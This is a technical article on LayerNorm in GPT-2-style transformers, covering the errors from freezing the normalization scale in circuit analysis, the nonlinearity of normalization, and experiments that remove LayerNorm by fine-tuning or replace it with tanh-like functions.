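With $\epsilon$ included, the tangent map removes slightly less of the parallel change. According to *A Limit Theory of Foundation Models* (2026), the term $\hat{u}\hat{u}^\top$ is then multiplied by $s/(s + \epsilon)$, where $s$ is the variance of the vector's entries. With a variance of 1 and a typical $\epsilon$ of $10^{-5}$, about one part in 100,000 of the parallel change remains. Riechers (2024), in *Geometry and Dynamics of LayerNorm*, calls the effect of $\epsilon$ "sometimes non-negligible", but it can matter only for vectors with very small entries.

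Multiplying the tangent map by the vector gives zero, although the normalized vector has length $\sqrt{d}$. This is an extreme case of Golden's observation that the Jacobian times the input does not reproduce the output. Neither map is right for every change along the vector. Halving the vector leaves the true output unchanged, as the tangent map predicts, whereas the frozen map predicts a 50% drop. Deleting the vector reduces the centred part of the output to zero, as the frozen map predicts, whereas the tangent map predicts no change. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) names the vanishing derivative along the vector as a possible source of error in attribution patching.

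### A change 10% as long as the vector

Suppose we add a vector one tenth as long to a centred vector. If the added vector is perpendicular to the original, the new length is $\sqrt{1 + 0.1^2} \approx 1.005$ times the old one by Pythagoras' theorem, so $\sigma$ rises by about 0.5%. The frozen map still divides by the old $\sigma$, so its output is about 0.5% too long. If the added vector is parallel to the original, the length and $\sigma$ both rise by 10%, so the true output doesn't change, while the frozen map's output grows by 10%.

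For changes in between, the cosine of the angle between the change and the vector determines the result. All lengths in the table are percentages of the length of the normalized vector.

| Cosine with the vector | Rise in σ | True change in output | Change predicted by frozen map | Change predicted by tangent map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% | 10.0% | 10% | 10.0% |
| 0.036 | 0.9% | 9.9% | 10% | 10.0% |
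| 0.5 | 5.4% | 8.2% | 10% | 8.7% |
| 0.9 | 9.1% | 4.0% | 10% | 4.4% |
| 1 | 10.0% | 0% | 10% | 0% |

The frozen map's output always points in the same direction as the true output, because both are the same vector divided by different numbers. Its percentage error equals the percentage change in $\sigma$.

The second row is typical of random directions. In $d$ dimensions, two random directions have a cosine of around $1/\sqrt{d}$, positive or negative, which is 0.036 for the smallest GPT-2 and 0.016 for a model with 4,096 dimensions. Random changes are therefore closer to perpendicular in wider models. *Observable Propagation* (2023) uses a similar argument to simplify the gradient of LayerNorm. The gradient contains two projections, one that subtracts the mean and one that removes $\hat{u}$. Both barely change the length of the direction under study, so dividing by the vector's length is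 a good approximation.

But a trained model need not write in random directions. Each component's output is part of the stream, so its cosine with the total is usually larger than a random direction's would be. Suppose the stream is a sum of 25 perpendicular vectors of equal length, one for the embedding and one for each of the 24 sublayers in the smallest GPT-2. Each has a cosine of 0.2 with the total, and removing one lowers $\sigma$ by 2%.

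In GPT-2 XL, sublayer outputs do not seem to be perpendicular to the residual stream. In *Residual stream norms grow exponentially over the forward pass*, Heimersheim and Turner (2023) calculated how fast the stream would grow if each sublayer's output were uncorrelated with it, and the result was far from the growth they observed. Sublayers must therefore write partly along the existing stream, which is the case where freezing works worst. A few "confidence neurons" in GPT-2's last MLP appear to work mainly by changing $\sigma$.

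A small error in $\sigma$ can also cause an error in a logit that is large compared with the effect being measured. Suppose a component adds 0.5 to a logit and the rest of the stream adds 20. If removing the component lowers $\sigma$ by 2%, the rest adds 20.4 instead. The logit falls by only about 0.1, while the frozen map predicts a fall of 0.5. Freezing $\sigma$ can therefore give nearly the right normalized vector but a poor estimate of one component's effect, as direct logit attribution sometimes does.

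### How much σ varies in real models

So far, we have frozen $\sigma$ at its value on one input, and the error came from changing that input. Freezing it at an average over many tokens adds another error, which depends on how much $\sigma$ varies between tokens. If a token's $\sigma$ is 10% above the average, the frozen map makes its normalized vector 10% too long, even if the input hasn't changed.

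The scale grows considerably with depth. Heimersheim and Turner found that the length of the stream in GPT-2 XL increases by about 4.5% per layer between layers 5 and 41, making it nearly five times as long. Most of the models they tested showed similar growth, though in some of EleutherAI's the stream gets shorter in later layers. Their preferred explanation is that a layer receives only the normalized stream, so it cannot easily cancel old information, because the size of the update needed would depend on $\sigma$. It can more easily make old information less important by writing new information at a larger size. They also found that the norms of the OV matrices grow at about the same rate as the attention outputs, which suggests that at least part of the growth comes from the weights.

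This growth does not make normalization nonlinear, because the normalizations in each block can divide by a different constant, and dividing by any constant is linear. A normalization is nonlinear only to the extent that it divides the vectors passing through it by different amounts.

One reason to expect those differences to be small is that a vector's squared length is the sum of its squared entries, and fluctuations mostly average out in a sum of many independent terms. If the 768 entries of a GPT-2 vector were independent and normally distributed with the same variance, the standard deviation of the length would be 2.6% of its mean. For 4,096 entries it would be 1.1%.

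Real entries are not independent, but Guda (2026), in *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams*, found a spread only two to three times this estimate. Across seven Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen models, the standard deviation of the stream's length was between 2.3 and 3.6% of the mean. These models use RMSNorm, so the same percentages apply to $\sigma$. However, Guda used 40 prompts of similar form in each model, so the spread over ordinary text could easily be larger. Guda also credits normalization with keeping the stream's length in this range, but that can't be the whole explanation in a pre-norm model, because normalization acts on a copy and doesn't limit the stream itself.

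The spread can be much wider in some unusual small models. *Dense Supervision Is Not Enough* (2026) studied models that apply the same blocks several times, and measured the final vector's length on 20,480 tokens of Wikipedia text. With RMSNorm before the prediction, the standard deviation was 16% of the mean in a model with 44 million parameters and 31% in one with 129 million. When training also scored the predictions after each earlier pass through the blocks, a few tokens developed such long vectors that the mean was 12 to 21 times the median. We can't infer much about GPT-2's $\sigma$ from such different models, but these results show that pre-norm training doesn't guarantee a narrow spread.

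### The first token and document boundaries

Heimersheim and Turner left the first position out of their averages because it behaves differently from the others. Its vector grows very quickly in the early layers, stays long through most of the model, and shrinks near the end. Baroni and colleagues measured the same effect in GPT-2 Medium, where the first token's vector grows from a length of about 500 to 3,600, mostly in layer 3. A length of 3,600 is close to ten times the length at other positions. Heimersheim reports that $\sigma$ also tends to be much larger at end-of-text tokens, which GPT-2 uses to separate documents.

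*Rethinking Normalization Placement for LLMs* (2026) describes a pre-norm model that gained layers in stages during training. The root mean square of the residual stream's entries rose from 7.1 to 11.5 for ordinary tokens and from 119 to 425, 37 times the ordinary level, for tokens at document boundaries. In a post-norm version, which normalizes the stream itself, both values stayed below 2.5.

A single average $\sigma$ would work very badly for such tokens. Dividing GPT-2 Medium's first token by the $\sigma$ of an ordinary one would make its normalized vector, and the keys and values that later tokens read from it, about ten times too long. Since many heads put much of their weight on the first token, the error would spread to the rest of the text. Exceptions like this make it less surprising that suddenly freezing every $\sigma$ breaks GPT-2.

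A large $\sigma$ can still be constant across prompts. The first token can attend only to itself, so its vector at every layer depends only on its own embedding and its fixed position. Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2026), in *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?*, use this to explain why heads in Llama and Mistral that read from the first token pass on nearly the same signal on every prompt. Both models begin every prompt with the same start token, so $\sigma$ at the first position is also the same every time, and a second constant for that position would be exact. Qwen adds no start token, so its signal depends on the prompt's first token.

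### What normalization can compute

The division by $\sigma$ can do much more than these small corrections suggest. Put a number $x$ next to a constant 1 and scale the pair to unit length:

$$(x, 1) \;\mapsto\; \Big(\frac{x}{\sqrt{1 + x^2}},\; \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + x^2}}\Big).$$

The first entry is an S-shaped function of $x$ that levels off at −1 and 1, much like tanh. The second is a symmetric bump that peaks at $x = 0$. A network that can shift and scale its inputs before normalizing them can therefore build nonlinear functions without any other activation function.

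Winsor (2022) explored the nonlinearity of layer normalization in Conjecture's *Re-Examining LayerNorm*. Stretching one coordinate before normalization pushes points towards two opposite ends, which could turn a temperature into "hot" or "cold". Shifting the points instead folds them, which could group very hot and very cold temperatures together, apart from moderate ones. With normalization as its only nonlinearity, a network with three neurons per layer learned to separate two classes of points arranged in a spiral. For a sphere cut into eight parts, with neighbouring parts in opposite classes, a deeper network made the classes almost linearly separable. Winsor also reports that such a network can classify handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset.

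Ni, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Nonlinearity of Layer Normalization*, prove a general result. For any $m$ points and any assignment of labels, there is a network of linear maps and layer normalizations that classifies all of them correctly, with only three neurons per layer and a number of layers proportional to $m$. Three neurons are needed in this construction because centring uses up one dimension, and the construction works in a plane. For two classes, it goes as follows:

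1. Project all the points onto a line, without letting two different points coincide.
2. Take the leftmost point and the next point to its right that has the same label. Shift the line so that the two are at equal distances on either side of zero, and lift all the points to a height equal to that distance.
3. Normalize, which moves every point onto a circle. The height of a point on the circle now depends only on its distance from zero, by the bump function above.
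4. Keep only the heights. The two chosen points have the same height, so they have merged into one.

All the points between the chosen pair have the other label, so any two of them that merge also share a label. The network repeats the last three steps until only one point per class is left, which takes at most $m - 2$ rounds. With more than two classes, Ni and colleagues add a step that prevents points with different labels from merging, and the depth is at most $2m$.

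Ni and colleagues also derive a lower bound on the VC dimension, which is the largest number of points that a network can label in every possible way. The VC dimension is at least $L + 2$ for a network with three neurons per layer and $L$ normalizations. The smallest GPT-2 has 25 normalizations, so a three-neuron network with that many could label at least 27 points in every possible way. This guarantee is modest compared with the size of a language model, but it doesn't limit what wider networks can do. Ni and colleagues also found that normalization becomes more nonlinear when it divides the neurons into groups and computes a separate $\sigma$ for each, whereas GPT-2 computes one $\sigma$ for all 768 entries.

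The width of the stream also explains why normalization can be a good activation function in these small networks but has so little effect on a typical change in a transformer. If the rest of the vector has length $R$ instead of 1, the S-shaped function becomes $x/\sqrt{R^2 + x^2}$. This is 29% below the straight line $x/R$ at $x = R$, but only 0.5% below it at $x = R/10$, which is the perpendicular case of the earlier example. One direction can easily make up most of the vector in a network with three neurons, but this is much harder in a stream with hundreds of dimensions and dozens of contributions, unless training favours it.

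Brody and colleagues found that without the division by $\sigma$, some keys can never get a head's highest score, whatever the query. With one-dimensional keys of 1, 2 and 3, for example, a positive query gives 3 the highest score and a negative query gives it to 1, so 2 never scores highest. More generally, a key cannot score highest if it lies inside the convex hull of the others, the smallest convex region that contains them all. Scaling all the vectors to the same length puts them on a sphere, where no point lies inside the hull of the rest. If $\sigma$ were a constant, the vectors would keep their different lengths and the problem could return.

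To test whether this happens in practice, they trained two four-layer language models on Wikipedia, one with the scaling and one without, both using vectors of 8 entries. In the model without scaling, between 32 and 51% of the vectors entering each attention layer could never receive the highest score. In the model with scaling, every vector could receive it, and the model reached a lower loss.

Brody and colleagues acknowledge that the effect is less evident in larger models, because a vector in many dimensions is much less likely to lie inside the hull of the others. Their guarantee also assumes that a query can point in any direction. In the smallest GPT-2, each head compares tokens in only 64 of the 768 dimensions, and projecting vectors of equal length onto fewer dimensions generally makes their lengths unequal. A particular head could therefore be unable to select some keys even with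 normalization.

These capacity results are weak evidence about what trained language models do. Winsor's networks had no nonlinearity except layer normalization, so training had to use it, whereas a language model also has attention and thousands of neurons in each block. Ni and colleagues chose their weights by hand to fit the points, and their proof gives no reason to expect gradient descent to find similar weights in a transformer. Brody and colleagues did train language models, but they compared two models trained under different conditions, and their vectors had about a hundredth as many entries as GPT-2's.

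A direct test has to stop $\sigma$ from varying in a trained model. If the model then failed suddenly, it could be because the model computes something with the differences in $\sigma$ between tokens, or only because it needs the division to bring the first token's vector down to a size that later layers can handle.

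## Removing layer normalization by fine-tuning

Heimersheim ran this test on the smallest GPT-2. Replacing every $\sigma$ with a constant at once broke the model, and further training didn't fix it. The loss either became undefined or stayed far above 20. A model that gave all 50,257 tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary the same probability would have a loss of 10.8, so the broken model did much worse than random guessing.

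Heimersheim instead froze the normalizations one at a time and trained the model in between, and the model recovered almost all of its performance. In the resulting LN-free model, every normalization divides by a constant.

### One normalization at a time

The smallest GPT-2 has 25 normalizations, 12 of which act on the inputs of attention layers. Heimersheim split each of these 12 into two copies, one for the queries and keys and one for the values, which gives 37 normalizations to freeze. The constants are averages of $\sigma$ over 16 prompts from OpenWebText, a public reconstruction of GPT-2's training data. The first token gets a separate average because its $\sigma$ is much larger than that of other tokens.

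The best of five schedules went as follows:

1. Train for 200 steps with every normalization intact. Each step uses about 490,000 tokens of OpenWebText.
2. Freeze the normalization before the first MLP, train for 20 steps, and continue in the same way through all 12 blocks.
3. Freeze the normalizations for the queries and keys, again 20 steps apart.
4. Freeze the normalizations for the values, 30 steps apart.
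5. Freeze the final normalization.
6. Remove the exceptions. Until this point, the model has a separate, larger constant for the first token, which it also uses for end-of-text tokens when computing values. End-of-text tokens now switch to the ordinary constant, and the first token follows 100 steps later.

This run took 1,200 steps, or about 590 million tokens. Most runs took around 1,000 steps (500 million tokens) and about two hours on a single GPU. All the weights continue to train, including the learned scale $\gamma$, so the model can correct a badly chosen constant, but it can't divide different tokens by different amounts.

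Heimersheim found the order of the replacements by trial and error. In an earlier account, *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning for an hour*, each replacement raised the loss from 3.0 to about 3.5, and sometimes to 5.0. After another 10 to 100 steps, the loss was usually back between 3.0 and 3.1. If Heimersheim changed too much at once, it jumped to around 8 and usually didn't recover. Freezing the final normalization raised the loss only slightly when done at the end of the process, but a lot when done at the beginning.

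Removing normalization was hardest for the values, and worked only once end-of-text tokens had the larger constant. This may be because a value vector several times too long goes directly into a head's output, while a key that is too long can only change an attention weight, which cannot exceed 1.

Gradual removal probably works because some normalizations are still intact. If a frozen normalization makes an MLP's output too large, the next intact one divides by a larger $\sigma$ and partly corrects the error. When all the normalizations are frozen, the uncorrected error passes from each block to the next.

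### Losses against two baselines

Heimersheim compared the LN-free model with the original GPT-2 and with a control that kept its normalizations and was trained for the same 1,200 steps. The evaluation also included the Pile, a large, varied text collection that includes source code and legal documents, and HellaSwag, a test in which the model picks the most plausible of four continuations.

| Model | Loss on OpenWebText | Loss on the Pile | HellaSwag accuracy |
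|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.095 | 2.856 | 29.6% |
| Control | 2.966 | 2.850 | 30.0% |
| LN-free | 3.000 | 2.900 | 29.5% |

On OpenWebText, the LN-free model's loss is 0.095 lower than the original's, but only because it has just been trained on that kind of text. Compared with the control, which received the same benefit, its loss is 0.034 higher on OpenWebText (3.5% higher perplexity) and 0.050 higher on the Pile (5%). There is no clear difference on HellaSwag, since half a percentage point on about 10,000 questions could be chance and all three models score close to the 25% expected from guessing.

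Heimersheim estimates that, with the same training compute, a difference of 0.05 corresponds to a model with about a fifth fewer parameters, and wouldn't expect anyone to remove normalization from a commercial model if it made the model that much worse.

The schedule also matters. A run that froze many normalizations at once never got below a loss of 3.1 on OpenWebText. But the run that spread the changes out most, making each one at a different step, reached 3.006, slightly worse than the best schedule.

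### Scaling up to GPT-2 XL

Baroni and colleagues, including Heimersheim, found that this method also worked on GPT-2 Medium, but the gradients exploded on Large and XL. They think this happened because the frozen constant didn't match the actual $\sigma$, which changes as the weights train. They also found a bug in the 2024 code, which had not treated the first token as intended. Fixing it made most of the process smoother, but removing the exceptions at the end then almost always caused a spike from which the model didn't recover.

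Baroni and colleagues therefore use a single constant for all tokens. They also recompute the average $\sigma$ during training and fix it only when they freeze a normalization. For Large and XL, they use a moving average over several batches, because the small batches that fit into memory sometimes gave unrepresentative values.

They also add an auxiliary loss that penalizes differences in $\sigma$ between tokens:

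$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}} = \lambda\, \mathbb{E}\big[(\sigma_t - \hat\sigma)^2\big].$$

Here $\sigma_t$ is the normalization scale of token $t$ at the final normalization, and $\hat\sigma$ is the average scale over all tokens except first and end-of-text tokens. The penalty still applies to those tokens, so training pulls their unusually large $\sigma_t$ towards $\hat\sigma$. The weight $\lambda$ is between 0.01 and 0.1, depending on the model.

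The new schedule is much faster, with only two or three steps between removals in Small and Medium and four to six in Large and XL. In some runs, the team could freeze all the MLP normalizations at once, or all those for queries and keys. Only the normalizations for values always needed steps between removals.

The table shows the LN-free model's loss minus the loss of a control model trained for the same number of steps. The filtered Pile leaves out every sequence with a token that never occurs in OpenWebText.

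| Model | Steps | Tokens | Gap on OpenWebText | Gap on the filtered Pile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 300 | 157 million | 0.067 | 0.065 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 500 | 259 million | 0.025 | 0.063 |
| GPT-2 Large | 600 | 310 million | 0.014 | 0.009 |
| GPT-2 XL | 800 | 413 million | 0.025 | 0.017 |

Baroni and colleagues report larger increases on the filtered Pile, of 0.025 to 0.096, because they compare with the original models there. For Large the increase is 0.081, but the control is 0.073 worse than the original, so most of that increase comes from training on OpenWebText rather than from removing normalization.

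The gaps are smaller in the two larger models than in Small, but they do not fall steadily, and the four runs also differ in learning rate, schedule and $\lambda$, so extrapolating from them to a much larger model would be rash. From Small to XL, the number of parameters rose about twelvefold, while the number of tokens rose less than threefold.

The gap stayed about the same throughout fine-tuning, although Baroni and colleagues had expected longer training to close it. They suggest that normalization gives a small, lasting benefit that more training can't replace. But part of the gap may come from their procedure, since Heimersheim's gap for the same small model was 0.034, about half of theirs. Extra training alone shouldn't explain that difference if extra training doesn't help. Heimersheim's slower schedule is a more likely explanation, although the two studies also used different validation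 samples.

### Three sequences with losses in the thousands and millions

On the unfiltered Pile, the LN-free XL has an average loss of 130, compared with 2.47 for its control. Its median loss is 1.09, close to the original model's 1.01. Three of the 10,000 test sequences cause the high average. If they account for all of the excess over the control, their average loss is over 400,000 per token.

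The three sequences come from a court opinion, a program in the Go language and a C++ header file. In the Go program, the high losses start at a tab character after a line break, where the loss is 51. Further on, even the word "The" has a loss of about 45,000. Individual losses in the three sequences reach the millions.

Losses of this size require enormous differences between logits. In an ordinary GPT-2, the final normalization prevents them by giving every vector the same length before the learned scale and the unembedding are applied. The earlier normalizations also keep an unusually long vector from producing large inputs to the next attention layer or MLP. The LN-free model has neither protection, so if a strange combination of tokens produces a long vector, later blocks receive an input far outside the range they were trained on and can make it even longer. Attention can then carry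 information from the oversized vector to later positions, which would explain why the model also fails on ordinary words.

Baroni and colleagues counted more than four million tabs in a million Pile sequences, so the LN-free model must handle most sequences with tabs reasonably well. Like the other filtered tokens, tabs did not appear in the data used for fine-tuning during LN removal. Filtering therefore removes the text on which one would most expect an LN-free model to fail. The effect isn't limited to XL. In GPT-2 Large, the gap to the control is 0.009 on the filtered Pile and 0.127 on the unfiltered one.

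A small average gap on familiar text can therefore hide a serious loss of robustness. OpenWebText was built to resemble GPT-2's training data, so the original model had probably seen few of these tokens either, yet its losses stayed normal. Limiting the damage from unfamiliar inputs may be one of the most useful things normalization does in a trained model.

### Turning every normalization off together, but slowly

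The failure at the start of this section could have two causes: changing every normalization together, or changing them suddenly. Kanavalau, Amo Alonso and Lall (2026), in *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers*, separate the two. They replace each normalization with

$$\beta + g\,\gamma \odot \frac{x - \bar{x}}{\sigma} + (1 - g)\,c\,\tilde\gamma \odot (x - \bar{x}),$$

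where one number $g$ controls the whole model. At $g = 1$ this is ordinary LayerNorm, and at $g = 0$ it is an affine map. The constant $c$ is the one that makes the two versions agree best, by least squares, just before the change begins. $\tilde\gamma$ starts as a copy of $\gamma$ and continues to train. In GPT-2 XL, $g$ falls smoothly from 1 to 0 over 650 steps. The model survives, so it is the suddenness that breaks GPT-2.

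Kanavalau and colleagues also explain why the final normalization is a special case. With it in place, making the last vector longer doesn't change the logits, so it can't reduce the loss. Without it, a longer vector produces larger logits, which reduce the loss whenever the correct token already has the highest logit. For example, logits of 2 and 1 give the first token a probability of 0.73. Doubling both raises it to 0.88, although the model has learned nothing new about the text. In small models trained without a final normalization, the logits grew rapidly.

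To prevent this, they add their own penalty, which pulls each token's $\sigma$ towards a fixed target, the average $\sigma$ when the change begins. Baroni and colleagues' loss is zero whenever all tokens have the same $\sigma$, whatever its value, so it does not stop all the vectors from growing together.

The table below compares the two methods, again by their gaps to the control. Both columns for each dataset use the controls that Baroni and colleagues trained.

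| Model | OpenWebText, one at a time | OpenWebText, all together | Unfiltered Pile, one at a time | Unfiltered Pile, all together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.067 | 0.056 | 0.034 | −0.019 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.025 | 0.033 | 0.083 | 0.050 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.014 | −0.001 | 0.127 | 0.031 |
| GPT-2 XL | 0.025 | 0.051 | 127.8 | 0.183 |

Neither method is consistently better on OpenWebText, but the gate does better on the Pile at every model size and avoids the severe failure in XL. Dividing by constants therefore doesn't inevitably cause that failure. The newer XL model may still fail on other unusual text, because three sequences in 10,000 are easy to miss and a different sample might contain others. Its gap of 0.183 is still the largest that the gate produced.

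In GPT-2 Large, the fully LN-free model matches its control on OpenWebText. This suggests that removing normalization doesn't always permanently worsen performance, although a difference of 0.001 between single runs is weak evidence by itself.

Keeping only the final normalization reduces the gap on the unfiltered Pile from 0.183 to 0.063 in XL, but increases it from 0.031 to 0.163 in Large. Keeping it evidently doesn't guarantee that a model will perform well on unfamiliar text.

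### Newer and larger models

GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model from 2019, still appears to be the largest language model from which anyone has removed normalization after training. Baroni and colleagues started work on the Pythia models but ran out of time. Their 2026 conference slides list generalization beyond GPT-2 XL and the causes of the instability among the open questions.

The paper's claim became narrower between versions. The abstract of the July 2025 preprint, *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, concludes that normalization "cannot play a substantial role in language modeling". The abstract of the ICLR 2026 conference version, *Small Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, says only that normalization is not essential for comparable performance "in these models". The change in the abstract matters more than the new title's restriction to small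 models, because the claim that a model can work without an operation is much weaker than the claim that the operation has no substantial role.

*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (Somani, 2026) extends the result to a different architecture, though not to a larger model. The aim was a model simple enough for a program to prove statements about parts of it. Somani trained a model the size of GPT-2 Small with LeakyReLU in the MLPs and sparsemax in place of softmax. Like softmax, sparsemax gives weights that sum to one, but it is piecewise linear in the scores and can set weights to exactly zero. Removing all 25 normalizations, over 5,000 steps and 1.3 billion tokens, raised the loss by only 0.0087. This figure compares the model with itself before those 5,000 steps. A control with the same extra training might have improved, so removing the normalizations may have raised the loss by more than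 0.0087.

*DaMN* (Ryabykin, Zhelavskaya and colleagues, 2026) removes normalizations from image models such as ViT-B and Swin-B, mainly to make them faster. Whether normalization can be removed from recent language models is still an open question. The longest vectors in these models may be a particular problem, and Kanavalau and colleagues note that their experiments do not test the extreme activations found in large modern models. Some newer models, including Qwen3 and Gemma 3, also normalize the queries and keys inside each head, so there would be more normalizations to remove.

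### What removal shows about the original model

Heimersheim argues that because GPT-2 adapts so easily, the common practice of freezing $\sigma$ in circuit analysis probably doesn't hide important behaviour. The experiments directly support the weaker claim that a model near the original GPT-2 can predict ordinary text almost as well with $\sigma$ fixed. They don't show that the original doesn't depend on variation in $\sigma$.

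The original model stops working if every $\sigma$ is replaced with a constant at once, as Heimersheim also stresses, and even a single replacement during the removal typically raised the loss by 0.5, a 65% increase in perplexity. This damage doesn't show that the model computes anything with $\sigma$, even though it seems to point that way, because it could come simply from vectors of the wrong size, such as the first token's.

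The speed of the recovery is better evidence. After most replacements, the loss was close to normal within 10 to 100 steps. A model can adjust the size of its weights in that time, but it probably can't rebuild an elaborate computation. So GPT-2 probably didn't use $\sigma$ for anything both complicated and important to its average loss.

Other parts of the model could still have taken over a simpler use of normalization during fine-tuning. If normalization was providing an S-shaped function of the residual stream, the thousands of MLP neurons in each block could learn that function instead. Similarly, fine-tuning made up for most of the damage from replacing four MLPs in Balogh's GPT-2 Medium, but that doesn't mean those MLPs had done nothing.

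The auxiliary loss trains the model to make $\sigma$ more constant, so a low final loss partly reflects how easily training can remove this variation, not only how little the original model used it. The auxiliary loss can't be the whole explanation, since Heimersheim removed normalization from GPT-2 Small without it. The first token's vector also loses its unusual length in runs without the auxiliary loss. The controls had neither the auxiliary loss nor frozen normalizations. A further control, with the auxiliary loss but intact normalizations, would separate the performance lost by evening out $\sigma$ from the performance lost by freezing it.

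An LN-free model also uses one constant for all tokens, whereas circuit analysis usually freezes $\sigma$ at its recorded value for each token. We therefore can't infer from an LN-free model's success how large the errors from freezing $\sigma$ are when researchers change or remove something in the original model.

### Replacing the division with tanh

Much larger models can work without computing $\sigma$ if they get another nonlinear function in its place. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers without Normalization*, replace each normalization with Dynamic Tanh, or DyT:

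$$\mathrm{DyT}(x) = \gamma \odot \tanh(\alpha x) + \beta.$$

The tanh acts on each entry separately, and $\alpha$ is a single learned number. Unlike normalization, DyT therefore gives an entry the same output regardless of the other entries in the vector.

Zhu and colleagues got the idea from plotting the inputs of trained LayerNorms against their outputs in two image models and a speech model. The points for a single token lie on a straight line because its entries share one $\sigma$. A token with large entries has a large $\sigma$ and therefore a flatter line. When many tokens were plotted together, the steep lines filled the centre and the flat ones filled the edges, so the points in deeper layers formed an S-shaped curve much like tanh. About 99% of the points were in the curve's nearly straight central part.

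They then trained Llama models with DyT from the start, each on 200 billion tokens of the Pile. At 7 and 13 billion parameters, the training loss was 0.01 higher than with RMSNorm, and at 34 and 70 billion it was the same to two decimal places.

These models are nearly 50 times as large as GPT-2 XL. They show that a transformer doesn't need to measure the size of each token's vector, but not that it can do without the nonlinearity, since applying tanh to every entry is no more linear than dividing by one shared number. DyT can even change a vector's direction, which dividing by $\sigma$ never does.

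Zhu and colleagues suggest that normalization matters because it squashes the most extreme values, about 1% of points. The LN-free GPT-2 models don't squash anything and still predict ordinary text well, so the squashing can't be essential for typical inputs. The three sequences that break the LN-free XL fit the hypothesis better, because there the model needs a limit on extreme values and has none.

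Tanh only approximates the S-shaped function that normalization computes, $x/\sqrt{R^2 + x^2}$, where $R$ is the length of the rest of the vector. This function approaches its limits more slowly than tanh does. *On the Mathematical Relationship Between Layer Normalization and Dynamic Activation Functions* (2025) derives DyT from RMSNorm using an approximation, and finds that a function of this inverse-square-root form resembles normalization more closely for outliers than DyT does. But a closer resemblance does not necessarily make a better model. *Stronger Normalization-Free Transformers* (2025) reports that Derf, a similar curve based on the error function, outperforms LayerNorm, RMSNorm and DyT on images, speech and DNA sequences.

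### Training without normalization from the start

An LN-free GPT-2 made by fine-tuning starts from weights trained at length with normalization, so it doesn't show that the model could have been trained without normalization from the start. The main difficulty in such training is keeping the gradients under control, which is also a problem for the tanh-like replacements.

Alekseev (2026), in *Subcritical Signal Propagation at Initialization in Normalization-Free Transformers*, calculates how much gradients grow on their way back through an untrained network. Let $q$ be the average squared entry of the residual stream, which grows in proportion to the block number $b$. The residual connection passes the gradient on unchanged, and the MLP adds to it. With LayerNorm, the size of this addition to the squared gradient is proportional to $1/q$, because the input to the MLP has been divided by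 $\sigma$. With tanh, only entries near zero let much gradient through, and the share of such entries falls more slowly, as $1/\sqrt{q}$. Over $B$ blocks, the total growth is roughly

$$\prod_{b=1}^{B}\Big(1 + \frac{k}{b}\Big) \approx B^{k} \quad\text{with LayerNorm,} \qquad \prod_{b=1}^{B}\Big(1 + \frac{k}{\sqrt{b}}\Big) \approx e^{2k\sqrt{B}} \quad\text{with tanh,}$$

apart from constants and slower-growing factors. The number $k$ depends on the initial weights and differs between the two cases, but setting it to 1 in both shows how differently the products behave. With 100 blocks, the first is 101 and the second more than ten million.

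Alekseev's experiments on image classifiers are consistent with this. Models with Derf were more sensitive than normalized ones to depth and initial weights, especially when $\alpha$ was initially large. A small $\alpha$ keeps more entries in the straight part of the curve, and it made training stable over a wider range of learning rates. Zhu and colleagues also had to adjust the initial $\alpha$ for their language models, while a standard value worked for most other tasks.

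Transformers with no substitute for normalization are mostly tiny, such as the four-layer TinyModel. For deeper networks, Kanavalau and colleagues mention techniques such as ReZero, which multiplies each sublayer's output by a learned number that starts at zero, so at first the residual stream passes through every block unchanged. A poor substitute can also raise the loss far more than removing normalization later. Somani trained a GPT-2-sized model from scratch with a piecewise linear replacement for LayerNorm, and its loss was 0.184 higher than the standard model's.

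Kanavalau and colleagues trained models with 1 to 30 million parameters on simple children's stories. They kept normalization fully active for the first 5% of training, then gradually phased it out by the end. Excluding one failed run, the fully LN-free models finished with losses 0.010 to 0.039 above those of normalized models. The gap was smallest at 30 million parameters, but even that model is only about a quarter the size of GPT-2 Small.

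## What changes in a model without layer normalization

Baroni and colleagues compare the LN-free GPT-2 models with the originals and the fine-tuned controls. They examine a standard interpretability method, a group of neurons that seem to depend on $\sigma$, and the first token's unusually long vector. Any difference between an LN-free model and a fine-tuned control comes from either the missing normalization or the auxiliary loss.

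### Why direct logit attribution goes wrong

Direct logit attribution estimates how much a component, such as an attention head, contributes to the score of a possible next token, excluding effects that pass through later heads or MLPs. The final residual stream is a sum of component outputs and the unembedding is linear, so only the final normalization prevents a logit from being split into contributions from each component. The method therefore freezes $\sigma$ at its recorded value.

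Write $r$ for the final residual stream and $c$ for the component's output, both centred, and $w$ for the unembedding vector of the token in question, with the learned scale $\gamma$ folded in. The estimate is

$$\mathrm{DLA}(c) = \frac{c \cdot w}{\sigma}.$$

To find the true direct effect, one subtracts $c$ from the stream, computes the new scale $\sigma'$, and compares the logits:

$$\mathrm{DE}(c) = \frac{r \cdot w}{\sigma} - \frac{(r - c) \cdot w}{\sigma'}.$$

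Subtracting the first equation from the second gives the error:

$$\mathrm{DE}(c) - \mathrm{DLA}(c) = (r - c) \cdot w\,\Big(\frac{1}{\sigma} - \frac{1}{\sigma'}\Big).$$

The change in scale multiplies the contribution of everything except the component, so even a tiny change can matter. Suppose a head contributes 0.2 and the rest of the stream contributes 20:

| Change in σ when the head is removed | Rest of the logit afterwards | True direct effect | Estimate |
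|---|---|---|---|
| Falls by 1% | 20.20 | 0.00 | 0.20 |
| Falls by 0.5% | 20.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| None | 20.00 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Rises by 0.5% | 19.90 | 0.30 | 0.20 |

Removing a perpendicular output a tenth as long as the stream would reduce the stream's length by 0.5%, which is enough to make the estimate twice the true effect.

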